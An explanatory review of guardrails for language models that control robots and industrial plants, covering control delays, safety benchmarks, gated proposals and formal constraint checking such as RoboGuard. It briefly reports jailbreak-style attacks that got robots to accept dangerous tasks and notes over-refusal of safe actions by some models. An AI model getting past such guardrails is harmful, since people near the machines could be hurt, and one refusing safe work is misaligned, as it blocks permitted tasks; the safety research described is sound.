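# Can users trust guardrails on language models that control physical systems?

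## What does it mean for a language model to run a machine, and what counts as a guardrail?

A language model is a computer program that has learned, from very large amounts of text, to produce plausible continuations of whatever text it receives. Chatbots are the most familiar use, but engineers have also begun to connect these models to physical equipment, where the output can set a robot's route, change an oven's temperature or move a mechanical hand. A guardrail is any mechanism meant to keep a model's outputs, or the actions they cause, within stated limits. If a chatbot's guardrail fails, someone still has to read the bad text and act on it before it has any physical effect, whereas a machine may carry out a bad output with no person in between. People who own such a machine, or work next to it, therefore need to know what would justify relying on its guardrails.

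Consider a warehouse where wheeled robots carry pallets. A supervisor types an instruction to fetch a pallet from a certain aisle, a language model turns the sentence into a plan, and the robot drives into the aisle at 1.2 metres per second, roughly walking pace. People walk there too. Barak Or (2026), in *Silent Failures in Physical AI*, uses a robot in much this position to show what can go wrong between a sensible instruction and a safe movement. (Or heads a company, STATE16, and published the review in its name.)

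### The control loop

Any machine that regulates itself runs a control loop. Sensors take measurements. On the warehouse robot, laser scanners and cameras measure the distance to nearby objects, and counters on the wheels measure how far the robot has rolled. Software combines the readings into an estimate of the state, which for the robot means its position, its speed and what is around it. A controller compares the estimate with a target and computes a command, which actuators (motors, brakes, valves) carry out. The sensors then measure the changed state, and the loop repeats. A room thermostat may repeat the loop every minute or so, while the loop that holds a robot's wheel at the right speed repeats hundreds of times a second.

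The controller bases its actions only on the estimate of the world. If the robot's map shows free floor at a spot where somebody is kneeling to pick up a box, the planning, steering and braking can all work perfectly and the robot will still hit them.

Most machines have several control loops, one inside another. On the robot, a very fast loop holds the wheel speed, a slower loop around it follows a path, and an even slower one picks the path. Each outer loop sets a target, called a setpoint, for the loop inside it. Language models are usually added at the outermost level. In *Large Language Models in the Loop*, Du and Chan (2026) ask under what conditions a model can join a control loop without making it unstable. They propose making the model a slow supervisor that adjusts goals and limits while a fast conventional loop keeps the machine steady.

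The survey reviews work on language models in control, robotics and systems of many machines, mostly published between 2021 and 2026, and does not claim to be exhaustive.

### Four ways into the loop

How dangerous a wrong output is depends largely on what lies between it and motion.

In the mildest arrangement, the model interprets data or pictures to advise a person, who decides whether to touch the machine. This happens at a human pace, over minutes or sometimes days. Boston Dynamics sells software that analyses the images its four-legged robot Spot collects on inspection rounds at industrial sites. *AIVI-Learning Now Powered by Google Gemini Robotics*, published by Boston Dynamics, reports that Google's Gemini models now do part of that analysis. The Robot Report's *Boston Dynamics and Google Deepmind are using Gemini to make Spot smarter* (2026) dates the announcement to 14 April 2026.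 Siemens (2024) provides an older example, an assistant on the soldering machines at its electronics factory in Erlangen that helps operators and maintenance engineers.

A model can also choose from a fixed list of actions written by engineers. It picks one, waits for the result and picks another, with seconds between choices. In a demonstration that grew out of a 2025 hackathon at Boston Dynamics, engineers had Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 direct the robot Spot as it tidied shoes and cans in a living room. According to Boston Dynamics' *Tools for Your To Do List with Spot and Gemini Robotics*, the model had only a few actions to choose from, which were going somewhere, taking a picture, identifying an object, grasping it and putting it down. Each action ran a short script that called Spot's programming interface, and Spot's existing software handled the walking, navigating and gripping. The model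 could do only what the interface allowed. The company calls the work experimental and "not a hardened application".

Here, the menu and the robot's ordinary controllers stand between the model's output and the robot's motion. The menu limits which actions the model can choose, but not when it can choose them. The model can select "put it down" whether the robot is facing a shelf or the top of a staircase. The engineers also found that short descriptions of the tools did not produce the behaviour they expected, and that small changes of wording made a noticeable difference, so the wording of the prompt is part of the control design in such a system.

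Writing control code and writing setpoints are rather different jobs. Siemens offers engineers an assistant that turns plain-language requests into code for programmable logic controllers, the rugged computers that switch motors and valves in factories. Hickman reports in *Siemens works with German engineering firm thyssenkrupp to bridge industrial skills gap* that engineers at a thyssenkrupp factory in Chemnitz use it. The model finishes its work before the machine starts, so engineers have ample time to check the output, as engineers did with the drives that a language model planned for a Mars rover. If they skip the check, the code runs at full machine speed with no model or reviewer present.

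A model that changes setpoints works while the machine is running, adjusting them every few seconds or minutes. For example, it might lower the warehouse robot's speed limit at a shift change. A conventional controller then drives the wheels according to the new setpoint. The controller will follow a bad setpoint unless someone has limited which setpoints it accepts.

A language model is most closely coupled to a machine when it controls the machine's movements directly. A vision-language-action model turns images and instructions into robot movements, issuing new commands several times a second or faster. Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics 2.5* describes a pair of models, one that plans and one that converts vision and language into motor control. According to Infobae's *Google prueba robot humanoide en fábricas de Mercedes-Benz* (2026), humanoid robots running this system sorted parts on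 working production lines at two Mercedes-Benz plants, in Hungary and Germany. They took metal brackets out of bins and laid them in trays in the order each car required, succeeding 96% of the time. DeepMind reported the figure itself, without outside verification, and calls the trial a pilot. The figure also measures only whether the robots completed the task, so it would not distinguish a dropped bracket from an arm hitting a worker.

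When a model directly controls a robot's movement, little stands between its output and the motion except the robot's motor controllers and any separate protection its builders have added. Du and Chan find that guarantees weaken as the model moves closer to the fast control loop. They contrast a system that writes factory code offline, where engineers can prove properties of the code before using it, with RT-2, an early vision-language-action model that came with essentially no formal guarantees. This ranking reflects what engineers can currently prove, not accident rates, and a well-fenced robot under direct model control may hurt fewer people than an unfenced one running unreviewed code.

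### Where models sit in an industrial plant

Operational technology (OT) means the computers and networks that run industrial and infrastructure processes. Engineers commonly draw it as a stack of levels called the Purdue model. The version below follows CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), guidance that the US cybersecurity agency wrote with eight other agencies.

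| Level | What sits there | Typical use of AI |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Sensors and actuators | Source of data for training models |
| 1 | Local controllers | Small predictive models, for instance to detect anomalies |
| 2 | Supervision of one process or line | Early warning of equipment faults |
| 3 | Supervision of the whole site | Maintenance forecasts, recommendations to operators |
| 4 and 5 | Business networks | Language models and AI agents, for workflow and analysis |

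Predictive machine learning, which estimates a number or a category from measurements, is typically used at levels 0 to 3. Language models are typically used at levels 4 and 5, far from direct control of equipment such as valves, and often work on data that the plant has exported.

This picture somewhat understates the risk, because code that an engineer generates with a model on an office computer ends up in a controller at level 1, even though the model stays at the top. The Purdue scheme also fits robots badly. A vision-language-action model takes in camera images and outputs motor commands, so both its input and its output are at level 0.

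### Why a slow model cannot close a fast loop

Suppose the warehouse robot has drifted 10 centimetres to the left of the line it should follow. Its controller moves it back towards the line at 2 centimetres per second for every centimetre of error. The controller measures the error, sets the speed, and holds that speed until the next measurement. If the measurements are *T* seconds apart, each round multiplies the error by 1 − 2*T*.

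With a measurement every 0.05 seconds, the multiplier is 0.9, and after two seconds, or forty rounds, the error is down to about 1.5 millimetres. If a language model does the same job with one answer every two seconds, the multiplier becomes −3. Each answer is correct for the error measured at that moment, but the robot keeps following it for two seconds. It sets off to the right at 20 centimetres per second and finishes 30 centimetres too far right. After the next answer it is 90 centimetres too far left, and after the third it is 2.7 metres too far right, which is far enough to hit the shelving in most warehouses.

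A gentler rule would stop the swings. If the robot corrected at a quarter of a centimetre per second for each centimetre of error, the error would halve every two seconds. But the robot would then take many seconds to recover from a knock that the fast controller would correct almost at once. The example also favours the model by assuming that each answer arrives the instant the measurement is taken.

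Braking shows the cost of delay more directly. Or's formula for the distance a robot needs in order to stop is

*d* = *vτ* + *v*²/(2*a*) + *m*,

where *v* is the speed, *τ* the delay between perceiving and acting, *a* the braking deceleration and *m* a safety margin. At 1.2 metres per second, with a delay of 0.25 seconds, braking at 1.6 metres per second squared and a margin of 0.2 metres, the robot needs 0.95 metres. If the decision to brake has to wait two seconds for a language model, it needs 3.05 metres. To stop within the original 0.95 metres it would have to crawl at about 0.35 metres per second.

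Slow processes tolerate delay better, and researchers have tried using a language model to control a greenhouse's climate directly. Faster models will also shift the boundary. UA.News' *Google DeepMind unveils Gemini Robotics 2.5 for robots* reports that the system runs on cloud servers, so its commands arrive with some delay. Google DeepMind also offers a lighter version that runs on the robot itself.

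The model's errors matter as well as its speed. Du and Chan treat the model's delay as ordinary network delay and a failed call as a lost message, both of which control engineers know how to handle. They treat a plausible but wrong answer as a disturbance, like a gust of wind. The machine stays near its target if the inner loop tolerates disturbances and the model's errors stay within some bound. Du and Chan offer this argument as a design template, not a theorem. The second condition may not hold, because a language model has no built-in limit on how wrong it can be.

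### The kinds of guardrail

Engineers have several places at which to put a limit. In the warehouse they would look like this:

- Safety training: the developer trains the model to decline or avoid dangerous plans.
- Written rules: the model receives instructions with each task, such as "never pass within a metre of a person".
- A checking model: a second model examines the plan before the robot starts.
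- Formal checks: software compares the plan with a safety specification, a precise statement of which states or sequences of actions are forbidden.
- Runtime assurance: a simple, checked component can override the unverified controller while the robot is moving.
- Interlocks: a fixed mechanism prevents a dangerous action unless set conditions hold, as when an open gate cuts power to the motors.
- Human approval: the robot waits until a person agrees to the plan.

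Safety training, written rules and checking models all depend on a language model behaving well. An interlock works regardless of the model's output, but it protects only against the hazard its designer had in mind. For example, a switch that stops a machine when its gate opens does not protect someone who is already inside with the gate closed.

### Judging an action in a situation

Chatbot guardrails estimate whether the text of a request or an answer is harmful, and the text usually contains most of the information they need. An instruction to fetch a pallet would rightly pass any such test, but whether the resulting movement is safe depends on facts that the instruction doesn't contain.

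In Or's version of the case, an obstruction leaves the robot with only 0.8 metres of reliably clear floor when it needs 0.95 to stop. A guardrail should block or change the command. With three metres clear, the same command from the same instruction would be fine. A guardrail for a machine therefore needs the proposed action, the estimated state, the limits in force and some evidence that the estimate is reliable. That evidence is easy to leave out. If the map is out of date and nothing checks its age, a text filter passes the harmless instruction and the motor controller accepts a speed that is safe only according to the map.

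The possible verdicts differ too. A chatbot that refuses has usually done no physical harm. For a machine, Or lists five outcomes: authorise the action, modify it, block it, switch to a fallback, or pass the decision to a person. The list is longer because blocking a command leaves the machine in its current condition, which may itself be dangerous.

Engineers call a condition a safe state if the machine can stay in it without causing harm. The warehouse robot is normally in a safe state when it stands still with its load lowered, but not if it is holding a pallet over a walkway or blocking a fire exit. A car that stops in the fast lane has not reached a safe state, a drone cannot simply stop, and a walking humanoid falls over if its motors lose power.

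Refusal causes a less obvious problem when the model supplies setpoints. In the scheme that Du and Chan describe, a call that fails or times out leaves the previous value in force. A refusal that contains no usable number would presumably have the same effect. Suppose the model sets a speed limit of 1.2 metres per second while an aisle is empty. If people then arrive and the next call returns no usable number, the limit stays at 1.2. Someone has to decide in advance how the system should respond when this happens, and build a fallback that works without the model.

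### What trust means here

Trusting a guardrail here means relying on it for a stated use, with evidence that justifies doing so. People rely on a guardrail when they drop other precautions because of it, such as when a warehouse takes down a fence or lets staff walk in the aisles while the robots are driving. Someone who thinks well of the guardrail but keeps the fence up is not yet relying on it.

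The stated use has to be fairly narrow. For the warehouse it might be this model of robot, below 1.2 metres per second, on dry floors, with pallets under a certain weight and trained adults on foot. Evidence for that use does not carry over to a shop where children run about, and it may not hold after the software changes. Boston Dynamics tells users of its inspection product that improvements to the model "automatically happen behind the scenes". That is convenient when a person reads the output and decides what to do. But if a model that steers a robot among people were updated this way, the warehouse would be relying on tests of the earlier version.

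## Does a model's own safety training hold when its output becomes action?

A warehouse robot run by a commercial language model already has one guardrail, the developer's training of the model to refuse dangerous requests. The warehouse can add another by writing its own rules into the prompt for each task. Both are cheap and need no new hardware, so an owner may be tempted to rely on them to protect the people in the aisles.

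### How safety training and written rules work

A language model produces text one word, or part of a word, at a time. It computes a probability for every possible next word, and the software picks one according to those probabilities. After its first training on bulk text, a model will continue a request for a poison recipe about as readily as a request for a cake recipe. The developer therefore trains it further on examples of good answers, some of them refusals. People or other models then grade its answers, and the developer adjusts the model to make highly graded answers more probable. Some developers write the grading standards as a list of principles called a constitution.

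Safety training makes a refusal more probable when a request resembles those in the training, but nothing then checks the model's output against a rule. If a typical instruction has a one-in-a-thousand chance of producing an unsafe plan, a robot that takes 200 instructions a day will receive such a plan about every five days. Engineers can set the software to pick the most probable word every time, which makes the model more repeatable but no safer, because a slightly different instruction can still lead to an unsafe plan instead of a refusal.

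Rules in the prompt also work by changing the probabilities of the model's outputs. Putting "never pass within a metre of a person" before the instruction makes the model more likely to produce plans that keep that distance. A speed limiter in the motor controller is different because it caps the speed whatever the plan contains.

A robot controlled by a language model can cause harm because someone deliberately asks for it, perhaps in a disguised request, or because the model makes a mistake. For example, a supervisor might send the robot to fetch a pallet, and the model might overlook a person kneeling in the way. Developers designed refusal training largely to prevent misuse, but most instructions in a warehouse are honest. A model could refuse every malicious request and still be poor at recognizing when a reasonable one has become dangerous.

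The survey *Vision-Language-Action Safety* (2026) reports that the most cautious of eight agents refused only 10% of the explicitly hazardous tasks in SafeAgentBench, a 2024 benchmark of simulated household tasks. Those agents are old by now, but Penn Engineering's *What it will take to make AI-enabled robots safer* (2026) describes research in which people got chatbot-controlled robots to accept dangerous tasks despite the manufacturers' guardrails.

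### Why habits learned in conversation may not carry over

As the pallet example showed, the wording of an instruction rarely determines whether the resulting movement is safe. George Pappas, an engineer at the University of Pennsylvania, gives the example of pouring hot water, which is fine over a mug but harmful over someone's hand. A model that has learned to react to alarming words would find few in either instruction. In *Refusals That Bend* (2026), changing the surroundings turned 20.2% of refusals by a planner with a written constitution into unsafe plans. Often the danger arose only from carrying out the instruction in that particular scene.

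Steps that are harmless one at a time can also add up to something harmful. Putting a bowl in a microwave is safe, and so is switching a microwave on, but if an earlier step left a metal spoon in the bowl, the sequence may start a fire. To catch this, the model has to keep track of what its earlier steps did to the room.

The third difficulty concerns vision-language-action models, which output movements. A developer usually starts with a model trained on text and pictures, then trains it on recordings of robots completing tasks, which pair camera images with the robots' movements. These recordings presumably contain few examples of a robot declining to move. Training on them may weaken the model's earlier habit of refusing, because the same internal numbers store both that habit and the new movements. A string of joint movements also can't express "I can't help with that", unless the developer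 teaches the model that standing still is sometimes the right answer.

This last argument is based on how the training works, not on measured refusals. The nearest evidence, from Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics* (2025), is mildly reassuring. Gemini Robotics-ER, a model DeepMind had specialised for robots, did about as well on questions about physical safety as the general-purpose Gemini 2.0 Flash. Specialising a model for robots therefore need not erase its knowledge of danger. But Robotics-ER answers in words, so its score doesn't show how a companion model that outputs movements would behave.

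### Recognising danger

Hospital records are a good source of accidents that test writers might not think of. In *Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?*, Jindal, Kalashnikov and colleagues (2025) used US emergency department reports to build ASIMOV-2.0, a Google DeepMind benchmark of physical safety. In one of its 319 written scenarios, a three-year-old has a pill from his grandmother's pill case in his mouth. The model has to choose the most likely injury from four options, judge how severe it would be, and judge how a proposed action would change the risk. Human raters supplied the correct answers.

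GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.1 named the right injury 92.3% of the time on average. The top models scored only 74% when asked whether an action would raise or lower the risk, and 66% when asked how severe the most likely injury would be after the action. These errors could matter more in a robot than errors in naming the injury, because a robot has to choose actions.

The models did worse again when the same kind of danger appeared in 287 short videos. GPT-5 scored 40% lower at recognising risks in video than in text, and Claude Opus 4.1 scored 27% lower, while Gemini 2.5 Pro lost less. Google's software generated the videos and drafted the scenarios, which might favour Google's models. The models also had to mark the last moment when a robot could have prevented the injury. Gemini 2.5 Pro was off by 0.75 seconds on average. The warehouse robot, moving at 1.2 metres per second,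 covers 0.9 metres in that time, which is nearly its whole stopping distance.

Smaller models generally did even worse. GPT-5 mini scored 20% lower than GPT-5 at naming the injury. This is a problem for robots, because usually only a small model fits on board and answers quickly enough.

### Acting on what the model knows

Answering a question about danger is easier than avoiding danger unprompted during a chore. *CAPSafe* (Farag, Stoyanchev and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models on both. In the first test, the models labelled 1,000 single actions in simulated homes as safe or unsafe, with half of them safe. In the second, they planned 243 household tasks, such as boiling a potato, in homes with about 96 objects and 12 potential hazards each. The hazards ranged from a cupboard left open to metal in a microwave. Every task had at least one safe plan. A simulator executed each model's plan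 step by step, checking for hazards along the way and at the end.

No task has a harmful goal, so this is a test of ordinary error. The table shows Farag and colleagues' results in per cent. The last three columns count only plans that completed the task without causing any hazard.

| Model | Unsafe actions recognised | Safe and successful plans, no safety help | With written guidelines | With guidelines, safe examples and self-review |
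|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 99.2 | 35.8 | 67.5 | 78.2 |
| GPT-5 mini | 97.4 | 25.1 | 43.2 | 48.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 96.4 | 25.9 | 44.9 | 63.8 |
| Qwen3-32B | 91.8 | 15.6 | 16.9 | 30.6 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 81.4 | 16.1 | 18.5 | 36.4 |
| GPT-4.1 | 78.4 | 16.5 | 31.7 | 44.9 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 72.2 | 11.9 | 12.8 | 29.2 |
| Qwen3-4B | 69.6 | 11.9 | 11.9 | 15.3 |
| Mistral 7B | 63.4 | 10.7 | 8.2 | 10.7 |

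Without safety help, Gemini 3 Pro completed 93% of the tasks, but about three in five of its successful plans caused at least one hazard along the way.

Part of the gap between the two tests arises because small error rates compound over a long task. Qwen3-32B recognised 91.8% of unsafe actions. If it avoided each hazard at that rate, independently, it would get past all twelve hazards in about 36% of tasks (0.918¹²). Its plans were actually hazard-free in 28% of tasks, so compounding accounts for most of the gap for that model.

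The same calculation gives 91% for Gemini 3 Pro, but only 37% of its plans were free of hazards without safety help. The model could evidently recognise most of these dangers when asked, in a question that included a reminder about safety. The share of hazard-free plans rose to 70% when the prompt included written guidelines, and to 85% when it also included safe examples and an instruction to review the plan for hazards. This suggests that the model had the knowledge but often didn't use it unprompted. The 91% is a rough estimate, since hazards in a real plan are not independent and not all twelve come up every time.

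Newer models generally did better, and Gemini 3 Pro, the most recent of the nine, was well ahead. Developers have since released stronger models, so the best score today is probably above 78%. But the test conditions were favorable, because the models received a complete and correct list of every object and its state, and didn't have to interpret camera images or rely on an outdated map. *SafetyALFRED* (2026) makes a similar comparison between answering questions and carrying out a chore, but uses rendered images, which are closer to what a robot has to work from. CAPSafe's scoring is strict, though, because a single open cupboard is enough to fail a plan. Still, not all the failures were minor, as GPT-5 mini and Claude Sonnet 4.5 triggered roughly 15% of the high-severity hazards.

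### When written rules help

The guidelines in CAPSafe nearly doubled the share of safe and successful plans for the commercial models but did little for most of the open ones. A model seems to need to be fairly capable to apply a general rule. Worked examples of safe plans were more dependable and improved the results of all nine models.

A written rule can also fail for the more basic reason that the model may misjudge which objects it covers. In another part of ASIMOV-2.0, Jindal and colleagues gave models a picture of several objects and a rule about the robot's body, for example that it cannot lift anything over 20 kilograms. The models had to point to the objects that the robot could safely handle. Across 164 such pairs, the best model pointed to a forbidden object 38.6% of the time and the worst did so 75% of the time. The errors clustered around the shape and type of the gripper.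 Rewording a weight limit will not fix the errors of a model that applies the limit but misjudges which crate is too heavy.

All nine models also completed fewer tasks with self-review than with the same prompt without it. For GPT-5 mini, the drop was large enough that fewer of its plans were both safe and successful.

### Proposals in an industrial plant

A model advising a chemical plant operator whose reactor is losing its cooling can name the fault correctly and still recommend the wrong remedy. In *ADMITBench*, Misra, Vyas and colleagues at the company Refiant and Imperial College London propose judging the recommended action separately from the diagnosis. They published the framework as a white paper in August 2026.

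The model must submit its advice as a structured record that includes the proposed action, the suspected fault, the supporting measurements, the checks already made, the model's confidence, whether the action can be undone, and the model's authority level. At the lowest level, the model may only advise. At the next, it may propose limited corrections for a person to approve, and at the highest, it may propose actions within a fixed menu and operating range. The model cannot raise its own level by arguing that the situation requires it.

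An independent evaluator, which is ordinary software and not another language model, then applies five gates:

- T0, the record: is it complete, and does it refer to equipment that exists in the plant?
- T1, the evidence: are the cited measurements available, recent and trustworthy?
- T2, the hazard: does the record address the danger that matters for this decision?
- T3, permission: do the model's authority, the operating procedure and the plant's condition allow the action?
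- T4, the consequences: does a simulation or rule predict that the plant stays within its limits for a set time?

A proposal that fails any gate gets no score, so a persuasive explanation cannot make up for missing evidence. Two further steps rank the proposals that pass and keep a record for auditors. The correct answer can be to recommend that someone verify a reading, keep the plant as it is or call a supervisor, which fits the previous section's point that a machine's guardrail needs more verdicts than yes and no.

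The gates apply the same rules every time, but people write the rules, and an incomplete procedure will produce misleading verdicts. ADMITBench comes with rule sets for two simulated processes, a stirred reactor and a distillation column, and Misra and colleagues state that passing it does not certify anything as safe. They report no results for any language model, so ADMITBench does not show how often real proposals fail each gate. They list evaluations of language models among their next steps.

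In *OperAItor*, Vyas and Mercangöz (2026), who also worked on ADMITBench, had models make the operator's decisions in a simulated acetone plant under 20 combinations of faults. The models could change setpoints or start spare pumps but could not bypass the plant's eleven automatic safety functions. When no one intervened, the plant stopped in 18 of the 20 cases, nearly always because a safety function tripped. Such a stop reduces production and counts as a demand on the protective system, but it does not mean that anyone would have been hurt.

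They first tested the gates on 20 scripted bad proposals, such as attempts to bypass a protective function. The gates blocked 12: four at T0, six at T1 and two at T3. Because the proposals were deliberately bad, this result shows that the gates can catch certain violations but doesn't measure how often a model fails. When real models made the proposals, rejections more often came from skipped or misordered procedure steps (T3) and from citing evidence that was not in the plant's trusted records (T1).

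The gates had a mixed effect on the plant. Without them, GPT-5 nano, Qwen3 8B and Mistral 7B each let the plant stop in seven cases, and Llama 3.2 3B in thirteen. With gates T0 to T3, stops fell to five for GPT-5 nano and seven for Llama, stayed at seven for Mistral and rose to eight for Qwen. Each combination ran once, so differences of one or two stops may well be chance. Llama's improvement was large, but the gates may have helped by steering it towards a useful action as it filled in the record, rather than by blocking bad actions. In four cases where a single pump failed, Llama did nothing without the gates but started the spare pump within 2.5 minutes with them.

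Some errors came from commands that looked harmless and were within the permitted range. In a separate set of runs, where GPT-5 nano could intervene every five minutes, a drum that collects liquid from the distillation column began to leak. The model lowered the drum's target level, the controller drew out more liquid, and the plant stopped at about 23 minutes. It would have run for about 46 minutes without the model's intervention. In another run, the model kept trimming throughput and adjusting pressure after a vent degraded, and the plant stopped about four hours in, after the original fault had cleared.

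More information in the prompt did not reliably help. In a follow-up on six failed cases, Vyas and Mercangöz added an operating manual and descriptions of how the process behaves. In several trials, GPT-5 nano and the larger GPT-5 mini kept proposing to pump more liquid out of a drum that was already draining.

All four models in the main trial are small, and larger ones might choose better. But the trial also gave them extra time by pausing the simulated plant while they worked. Qwen3 8B with all five gates took an average of 398 seconds per decision. When the pump that returns liquid to the column fails, the plant shuts down after about 414 seconds, so a decision at that pace would come just before the shutdown.

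### What safety training can do that an interlock cannot

A model with a broad knowledge of accidents can respond to a danger nobody planned for, such as a child picking up his grandmother's pill, the first time it comes up. Nobody fits a robot with an interlock for that case, and a laser scanner would register the child only as an obstacle to drive around. Of the other guardrails listed in the previous section, only a second model checking the first and a person watching can respond in this way. The model's own safety training also works on every task without anyone's attention.

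Models' safety in physical tasks also seems to be improving. *Gemini Robotics 1.5* (2025) reports that Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 did better than its predecessor at recognising risks, judging the consequences of actions and knowing when to intervene. Jindal and colleagues report that models of all sizes obeyed physical limits better when they had more computing time to reason before answering, and that after further training on such reasoning, their own models outperformed every other model they tested. *Gemini Robotics* reports that safety training and a written constitution can limit the damage when a hostile prompt tells the model to treat undesirable behaviour as desirable. Google DeepMind made all these measurements itself, mostly with its own benchmark, so outside confirmation would be useful.

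Too much caution can also cause problems. In CAPSafe, Gemini 3 Pro wrongly labelled 23% of the safe actions as unsafe, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrongly labelled 21%. Excessive refusals are annoying in a chatbot, but a warehouse robot that stops for one safe instruction in five will block aisles, and its supervisors may look for ways around the refusals.

A better-trained model should make fewer dangerous proposals, which leaves the other guardrails with less to catch. How much less depends on the site, and an owner can't work it out from a benchmark score in simulated kitchens. Google DeepMind's approach to safety in *Gemini Robotics 1.5* relies on the model and also on low-level systems, such as collision avoidance, that take over when needed.

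## Can a second model turn safety rules into checks on the first?

A planner is the language model that proposes what a machine should do next. As the household tests showed, its plan can break a safety rule even when the rule is in its prompt. To avoid relying on the planner to follow the rules, engineers can have a second language model translate them into a formal language. Ordinary software then checks each plan against the formal rules in the same way every time.

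Ravichandran, Robey and colleagues built RoboGuard, a guardrail of this kind for mobile robots, and described it in *Safety Guardrails for LLM-Enabled Robots* (2025). The journal version appeared in *IEEE Robotics and Automation Letters* in 2026.

### How RoboGuard works

1. Before the robot starts, its owner writes safety rules in plain language and describes what the robot can do.
2. As it moves around, the robot maintains a map of places and objects. The map is its world model, the machine's stored estimate of its surroundings and its own state.
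3. A language model reads the rules and the map, reasons step by step about how the rules apply there, and writes constraints that name particular places and objects.
4. The planner turns the user's instruction into a plan.
5. Software checks the plan against the constraints. If the plan complies, the robot carries it out. If not, the software substitutes a compliant plan that departs as little as possible from the user's wishes.

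The model that writes the constraints doesn't receive the user's instruction, so a user can't prompt it to drop a rule. The owner also doesn't have to list every object in advance. For example, given a rule against blocking emergency exits, the model uses the map to identify which doors are exits.

### One rule in words and symbols

RoboGuard's constraints are formulas in linear temporal logic (LTL), a formal language for rules about order and time, such as "never enter" or "leave after entering". LTL treats a plan as a sequence of steps, and at each step a basic statement such as "the robot is at the doorway" is true or false. Formulas join these statements with "not" (¬), "and" (∧) and "if … then" (→), and add symbols for time. The symbol □ means "at every step from now on", ◇ means "at this step or some later one", and ○ means "at the next step".

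Let *p* stand for "the robot goes to the person" and *d* for "the robot is at the doorway". The rule "never go to the person, and if you enter the doorway, leave it" becomes

□¬*p* ∧ □(*d* → ◇¬*d*).

The software converts the formula into an automaton, which is a set of states with rules for moving between them. This formula needs three states, which we can label "clear", "must leave" and "violated". The automaton starts in "clear". A step at the doorway moves it to "must leave", and a step elsewhere moves it back to "clear". Going to the person moves it to "violated", and no later step leads out of that state. The software runs through the plan one step at a time and accepts it if the automaton finishes in "clear". A plan that finishes in "must leave" fails because it leaves the robot in the doorway.

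In the example that Ravichandran, Robey and colleagues print, a comment beside the doorway constraint says that the robot must leave immediately, but the formula only requires it to leave eventually. A formula for leaving at the next step would be □(*d* → ○¬*d*). The two versions disagree about a robot that waits in the doorway:

| Plan | "Leave eventually" | "Leave at the next step" |
|---|---|---|
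| Shelf, doorway, corridor | Accept | Accept |
| Shelf, doorway, wait there, corridor | Accept | Reject |
| Shelf, doorway | Reject | Reject |
| Shelf, person | Reject | Reject |

An owner who wanted the strict rule but got the loose one would receive no warning, because the formula is valid and the automaton applies it correctly. Even the strict version counts steps rather than time, so a plan would pass if it spent ten minutes photographing the doorway in a single step.

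The constraint about the person also has a gap. It forbids only a destination, so a plan to go to the shelf passes even if the route runs right beside the person. The robot's collision avoidance has to handle that case.

### The test results

Ravichandran, Robey and colleagues tested seven harmful behaviours, including harming people and blocking emergency exits. They ran 210 simulated evaluations for each type of attack on the planner and tried 35 harmful prompts on a real robot. They used OpenAI's GPT-4o both as the planner and to write the constraints.

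RoboGuard cut the share of unsafe plans that the robot executed from 92.3% to 2.3% in simulation and from 100% to zero on the real robot, although the 35 real-robot trials are too few to rule out a failure rate of several per cent. The robot performed safe tasks as well with RoboGuard as without it. When the adversary could see the guardrail's internal state, the robot executed 5.2% of unsafe plans.

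The automaton enforces every constraint it is given, so the unsafe plans that got through presumably exposed a missing or incorrect constraint. Another experiment, which used only maps of office buildings, supports this explanation. When Ravichandran, Robey and colleagues stopped the constraint-writing model from reasoning step by step, the failure rate rose from 4.3% to 12.8%. RoboGuard is therefore no more reliable than the model that writes its constraints, even though a language model no longer enforces them.

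The tests measured these large reductions under hostile conditions that most warehouses will rarely face. They provide less evidence about unintentional mistakes, such as a planner overlooking a spoon in a microwave. A rule against harming people covers that case in principle, but the constraint-writing model would have to identify the spoon as a hazard. When both models are GPT-4o, it may overlook the same things as the planner.

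### What the guarantee covers

RoboGuard guarantees that a plan obeys the constraints the model wrote, but not that those constraints correctly express the owner's rules, as Ravichandran, Robey and colleagues acknowledge. People choose the general rules, but nobody reads the constraints before they take effect, because the model has to write new ones as the map changes.

The guarantee also depends on the map. Ravichandran, Robey and colleagues illustrate this with a person who is not yet on the robot's map. If that person is standing behind a shelf when the robot starts, for example, the model cannot include them in a constraint, and a plan to drive behind the shelf passes. RoboGuard keeps rereading the map during operation, so it can forbid going to the person once the robot has detected them. Until the map and the constraints are updated, the robot keeps driving under the old constraints.

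The same five researchers, joined by David Snyder, have since tried to do without a prepared map. Ravichandran, Snyder and colleagues (2026), in *Contextual Safety Reasoning and Grounding for Open-World Robots*, describe CORE, in which a model infers the rules directly from camera images. On seeing a wet-floor sign, for example, the model can declare the area around the sign unsafe. Other software finds the sign in the image and marks the corresponding patch of floor on a grid. For each square of the grid, it computes

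*P*(safe) = *n*(safe) / (*n*(safe) + *n*(unsafe)),

where the two counts are how often the robot has observed the square as safe and as unsafe. Squares below a chosen threshold are off limits. A safety filter, a component that changes a proposed command as little as possible so that stated limits hold, then keeps the robot out of them.

CORE prevented unsafe plans nearly five times as often as methods that could not reason about the context. But its guarantee assumes that the robot detects a dangerous area before entering it, so it depends on the camera's detections as RoboGuard's depended on the map. Taking more images helps only to a limited extent, because glare that hides a sign in one image will probably hide it in the next. If each look were independent, a camera that missed a sign 20% of the time would miss it five times in a row only about once in 3,000 attempts. Ravichandran, Snyder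 and colleagues allow for missed detections by using cautious detection rates and by setting aside part of the permitted risk for dangers the model can't recognise at all.

### How often models write the wrong rule

GPT-4o dates from May 2024, and there appears to be no published replication of RoboGuard with a newer model. But researchers have tested recent models on translating English into LTL.

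In *End-to-End Abstraction-Based Control with LLM-Enhanced NL-to-LTL Translation*, Bayat, Ozay and colleagues (2026) randomly generated 897 distinct LTL formulas and added rewritten versions of many of them. They used fixed grammar rules to turn the formulas into English and had three language models paraphrase the sentences. Other models then translated the English back into LTL. Software checked whether each answer was logically equivalent to the original, so an answer could be correct even if its formula was written differently.

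Claude Opus 4.7 was right 68% of the time, or 69% with a few worked examples in the prompt. GPT-5.5 scored 63% without examples and 67% with them. Accuracy fell as the formulas became longer and as more time symbols were nested inside one another.

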